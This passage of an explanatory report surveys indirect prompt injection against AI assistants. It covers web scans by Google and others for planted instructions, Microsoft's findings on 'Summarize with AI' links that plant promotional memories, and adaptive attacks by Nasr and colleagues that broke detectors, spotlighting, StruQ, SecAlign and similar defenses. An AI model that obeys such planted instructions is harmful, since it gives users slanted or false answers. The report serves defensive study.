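The 3.9% is also an average over instructions with very different chances of changing a summary. A request not to train on a page has no visible effect on the page's summary, and extraction removes instructions in headers before the model reads them. The rate for promotional instructions that reached the model could therefore be quite different. Khodayari and colleagues tested a single request for a summary, without the search, system prompt or safeguards of a commercial assistant.

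### Google's scan

Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers searched for common phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They had the same trouble with harmless matches, mostly from educational material about prompt injection.

Many of the remaining attempts were pranks, such as a hidden request for AI assistants to change their tone. Other site owners wanted to keep AI systems away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found businesses telling assistants to promote them over competitors, as Greshake and colleagues had predicted in 2023. Most of these attempts were simple, but an automated marketing tool seemed to have written at least one longer, more elaborate instruction.

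Google considers some planted instructions helpful, such as one that asks AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. The same method could add misinformation, so a filter can't classify an instruction as helpful or harmful just by whether it addresses an AI system.

Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This rise may be a poor measure of corrupted answers, because Google applies the label "malicious" to attempts to steal data or delete a user's files, and lists promotion separately. Google also doesn't give the number of cases and found few attempts at data theft, so a few new pages could account for much of the rise.

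### "Summarize with AI" links

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using these buttons to promote themselves, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Besides asking for a summary of the page, the request includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction in its memory, it can influence answers weeks later.

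Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries that included health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained entire advertisements for the assistant to remember. Free tools and plugins let website owners create these links without technical skill. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get more citations from AI.

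This is a borderline case of indirect prompt injection. It fits the definition because a third party writes the instruction and the user is the victim. But the instruction arrives as the user's own message rather than inside a retrieved page, so even a model that ranks its sources of text correctly would treat it as a request from the user. The user can also, in principle, read the prompt by hovering over the link or looking at the assistant's input box.

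Microsoft counted only attempts. It doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior that people had reported in Copilot, its own assistant. Its example of an executive who signs a contract worth millions on the advice of a manipulated assistant is fictional.

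### How serious the problem is

Google says the activity it found had "limited sophistication", but it expects attacks to become more common and advanced as AI systems become more valuable targets. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that planted instructions on web pages are "not yet a dominant threat" but common enough to deserve attention. Microsoft is more alarmed and warns readers that their assistant "may already be compromised".

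Microsoft has good evidence that ordinary businesses will plant text to influence AI recommendations. Its evidence of harm is much weaker, and it sells security software that can search for these links. The calmer assessments fit the data better, since planted instructions are rare, mostly crude, and seldom work on the models that Khodayari and colleagues tested. Google also has a commercial interest, as the maker of Gemini, but the independent study by Khodayari and colleagues supports the calmer view too.

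Neither web scan looked for false content without planted instructions, which can also corrupt AI answers. Germain misled three widely used AI products with one short article, and a company could influence answers by publishing a flattering ranking of its own products. None of these investigations measured how many people received a corrupted answer or acted on one.

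## Defenses and how they have been tested

Developers can try to stop an attack when the application reads a page, when it assembles the context, or when the model writes its answer. Most published defenses did well in their designers' own tests, which usually relied on a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can study the defense and keep changing the text until something works, which security researchers call an adaptive attack.

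Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, ten of them against prompt injection. They used automated methods that improve each attempt based on the last, and held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, though the designers of most had reported success rates near zero.

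These rates are close to a worst case. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defense, not how much effort it would take. Few camera sellers would put in that much effort. The rates also don't show which defense is best, since the tests differed.

### Removing hidden text

An application can drop any text that a human visitor wouldn't see. It opens the page as a browser would, checks the position, size and color of each piece of text, and passes only the visible parts to the model. This would remove the white-on-white line from the Tarn 5 page. It would also have removed the hidden fake reviews in the Guardian's test of ChatGPT, which contained no instructions for a detector to find.

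Ordinary text extraction is a poor substitute, since it kept the white text in Saxton's test.

Removing hidden text doesn't stop instructions that are in plain view, and attackers don't always need to hide them. A website that recognizes an assistant's crawler, as Tenable's did, can send it a separate page with the instruction in ordinary black type. Removing hidden text can also delete image descriptions and screen-reader labels, which may be the only text that explains a chart.

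### Detecting planted instructions

A detector checks each page before the model receives it and blocks any that seem to contain instructions for an AI system. The simplest detectors search for known phrases. Others are classifiers, small models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text.

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described a dilemma for filters that look for injected instructions. A filter too simple to follow instructions is safe from them, but it will probably miss an instruction that the attacker has encoded. A filter that can decode the instruction may itself be an LLM, in which case the attacker can plant instructions for it too.

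Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors, succeeding more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Their automated attacker received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which someone posting a web page normally wouldn't. But only Model Armor is proprietary, so an attacker could run the other three themselves and get the same scores.

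Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to block them would also block many real notices. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against crude attacks. Most planted instructions on the public web are crude copies of a few templates, which a detector could learn to recognize.

False alarms are a bigger problem on the open web, because so few pages contain planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 8 affected pages per million. Suppose a detector catches all 8 and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean pages:

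> correct flags: at most 8
>
> false alarms: 999,992 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the flagged pages would contain a planted instruction. If ten times as many pages were affected, the share would still be about 7%. At the original rate, false alarms would outnumber correct flags unless the detector wrongly flagged no more than one clean page in 125,000.

How much this matters depends on what the application does with a flagged page. A search assistant can skip one page in a thousand and use the next result, but an email assistant that skips one message in a thousand will eventually miss something important. The errors would also cluster by topic. Articles about prompt injection caused many of the false matches in both large web scans, so an assistant with a similar detector might struggle to answer questions about the subject.

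Detector studies often use a very different mix of texts. In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025), Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues trained and tested detectors on a collection that was half malicious. With a million texts in that proportion, the imaginary detector above would flag 500,000 attacks and 500 harmless texts, so 99.9% of its flags would be correct. The harmless examples were also easy to tell apart from the attacks, because they were sentences from Wikipedia, while the attacks came from a prompt injection contest and often included the word "ignore". Recipes or instruction manuals would be a harder test because they are full of commands.

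Two other detectors look for changes in a model's behavior. One of them, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspect text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. Nasr and colleagues tried to write text that would pass this check and also make the application's model do a different job, such as sorting messages into spam and normal instead of judging their sentiment. They succeeded in every case, and the model did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. The attacks made the application give wrong answers, so the result applies directly to corrupted answers.

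The other detector, MELON, runs the task twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarize. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction to take it probably came from the retrieved text. The attack success rate was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. MELON compares only actions, so it wouldn't detect a planted instruction that just changes a summary.

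### Marking the retrieved text

Once a page is in the context, the developer can help the model distinguish it from the user's request. Microsoft's spotlighting method uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and the system prompt explains how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text so that the model keeps following it. Both methods take few resources and don't require retraining the model.

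Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an attacker tries to hijack an agent's actions. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Competition participants also found 265 ways past spotlighting and 178 past prompt sandwiching.

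Markers are only more text in the context, so they work only if the model follows them. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with role labels, the four models registered users' messages as user text even under a "tool" label, which points to the same weakness. Marking also can't help with false content. The assistant is supposed to use the reviews on a camera page, and marking them doesn't show which ones the seller invented.

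### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to prioritize instructions by their source. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above retrieved text. When two of these conflict, training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one.

Two research methods train models specifically to ignore planted instructions. StruQ trains a model on examples in which the retrieved text contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign gives the model a pair of answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the planted instruction, and trains it to prefer the first.

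In StruQ's test, an attack succeeded if the model wrote a phrase the attacker chose instead of answering the question. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every case they tried. Meta SecAlign is a model trained with the second method. Its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but adaptive attacks raised it to 96%.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Models became more robust when developers kept generating fresh attacks during training.

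A model also can't ignore every instruction in a document, because users often ask for help with documents that contain instructions. In Howard's test with the algebra quiz, the user asked for a complete answer sheet, so a model could put the user's request first and still solve the hidden problem.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that doesn't depend on the model resisting every planted instruction. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model processes the untrusted text but can't take actions. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks each action against a set of rules.

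Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a supplier's email and send the summary to a colleague. The first model writes a program that finds the email, summarizes it, and sends the summary to the colleague. If the email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the assistant does not forward it, because the model that chose the steps never received the email.

The summary is less safe because the second model has to write it from the attacker's text. A planted instruction can still make that model give the wrong amount for an invoice, and the software would then send a false summary to the right person. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent attacks that only change what a summary contains. It would probably not have prevented the false invoice amounts in Gibney's test.

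### Comparing, weighing and citing sources

None of the defenses above would have stopped Germain's article about hot dogs, which had no hidden text and no instructions. To catch false content like this, an application has to check whether its claims are likely to be true.

One defense is to compare sources. The application could have the model answer from each page separately and keep the answer that most pages support. If one page in ten is false, the majority answer still comes from the other nine. But for most questions in the main PoisonedRAG test, the attacker supplied all five texts that the application retrieved, so a vote would have produced the false answer. An attacker needs only three of the five for a simple majority.

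In experiments by Dong and colleagues, more searching helped somewhat, but most of the misinformation still worked on their deep research application, which is built to review what it finds. Comparing sources also assumes that they are independent. Several blog posts repeated Germain's claim, and simply counting sources would have made each post look like further support.

An application can also give more weight to reliable sites. This should help against a new website that nobody links to, but less against a false review on a well-known shop's site. It can also hurt accurate small sites, such as a local restaurant's page listing its opening hours. The application also has to judge a page's reliability using information from outside the page. When Nestaas and colleagues hid a line that called one page the only reliable source on their laboratory, two assistants repeated the claim.

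Citations rely on the user to check the source. A link to the Tarn 5 page would let a careful shopper find the 2.1 average rating. But Greshake and colleagues warn that citations may make people trust an answer more than they should, since a model can misreport the page it cites. Checking is hardest when the source is very long or in a language the user can't read. An assistant may also fail to cite the page that influenced it, as Bing did in most of the successful cross-site attacks by Nestaas and colleagues. And if the site uses cloaking, a user who follows the link sees a harmless page.

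### Figures from AI companies

AI companies publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table gives figures from 2026. The, figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the technology news site VentureBeat, and those for later Claude models come from The Decoder, which took them from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The last row comes from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, which reports the share of attacks that failed.

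| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
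| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

The results for Opus 4.6 depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts, so a single rate for a model doesn't mean much. Rates from different companies aren't comparable, because each company chooses its own attacks. Within Gray Swan's test, however, the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between one Opus model and the next is a real improvement.

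OpenAI's figures show that indirect attacks are much harder to stop than direct ones. About 1 in 10,000 direct attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded, according to Cross, compared with nearly 3 in 100 indirect ones.

These tests mostly measure hijacked actions. Anthropic's card for its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, covers the subject under the heading "Prompt Injection in Agentic Systems", according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, which it calls the only known benchmark to achieve any. The benchmark lists attackers' goals as data theft, ransomware and unauthorized changes to systems. One sample task is to analyze a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. A slanted recommendation could cost the user a lot of money, but it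 isn't one of the listed goals.

A model that resists planted instructions to send someone a file will probably also resist many planted instructions to praise a camera, since both attacks depend on the model following instructions from an untrusted source. The figures are much weaker evidence of how models handle pages without instructions, some of which misled even GPT-5 in tests by Dong and colleagues.

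### Whether a complete fix is possible

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view that month, and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a complete fix.

In voluntary guidance from NIST, Vassilev and colleagues similarly recommend combining training, detection and careful handling of input, but warn that none of these stops every attack. They suggest that designers assume an injection can happen whenever a model processes untrusted text, and limit the damage, for example by giving different models different permissions. Like CaMeL, restricted permissions protect mainly against harmful actions, and an assistant with no permissions can still give a false answer.

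The best case for optimism comes from Opus 5. The Decoder suggested in July 2026 that the model may have solved prompt injection for browser agents, and Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The evidence supports Cherny's more modest claim. But zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios would be unsurprising even if the true success rate were 1% or 2%, and the model failed 2.0% of the time in Gray Swan's test.

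Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can show that a defense is broken but can't prove that it is secure, because the next attacker may try something new. Proof would have to come from the design of the system, as CaMeL attempts for actions. A comparable guarantee is unlikely for the truth of a summary, since even a model that never followed a planted instruction could still repeat false claims from a page.
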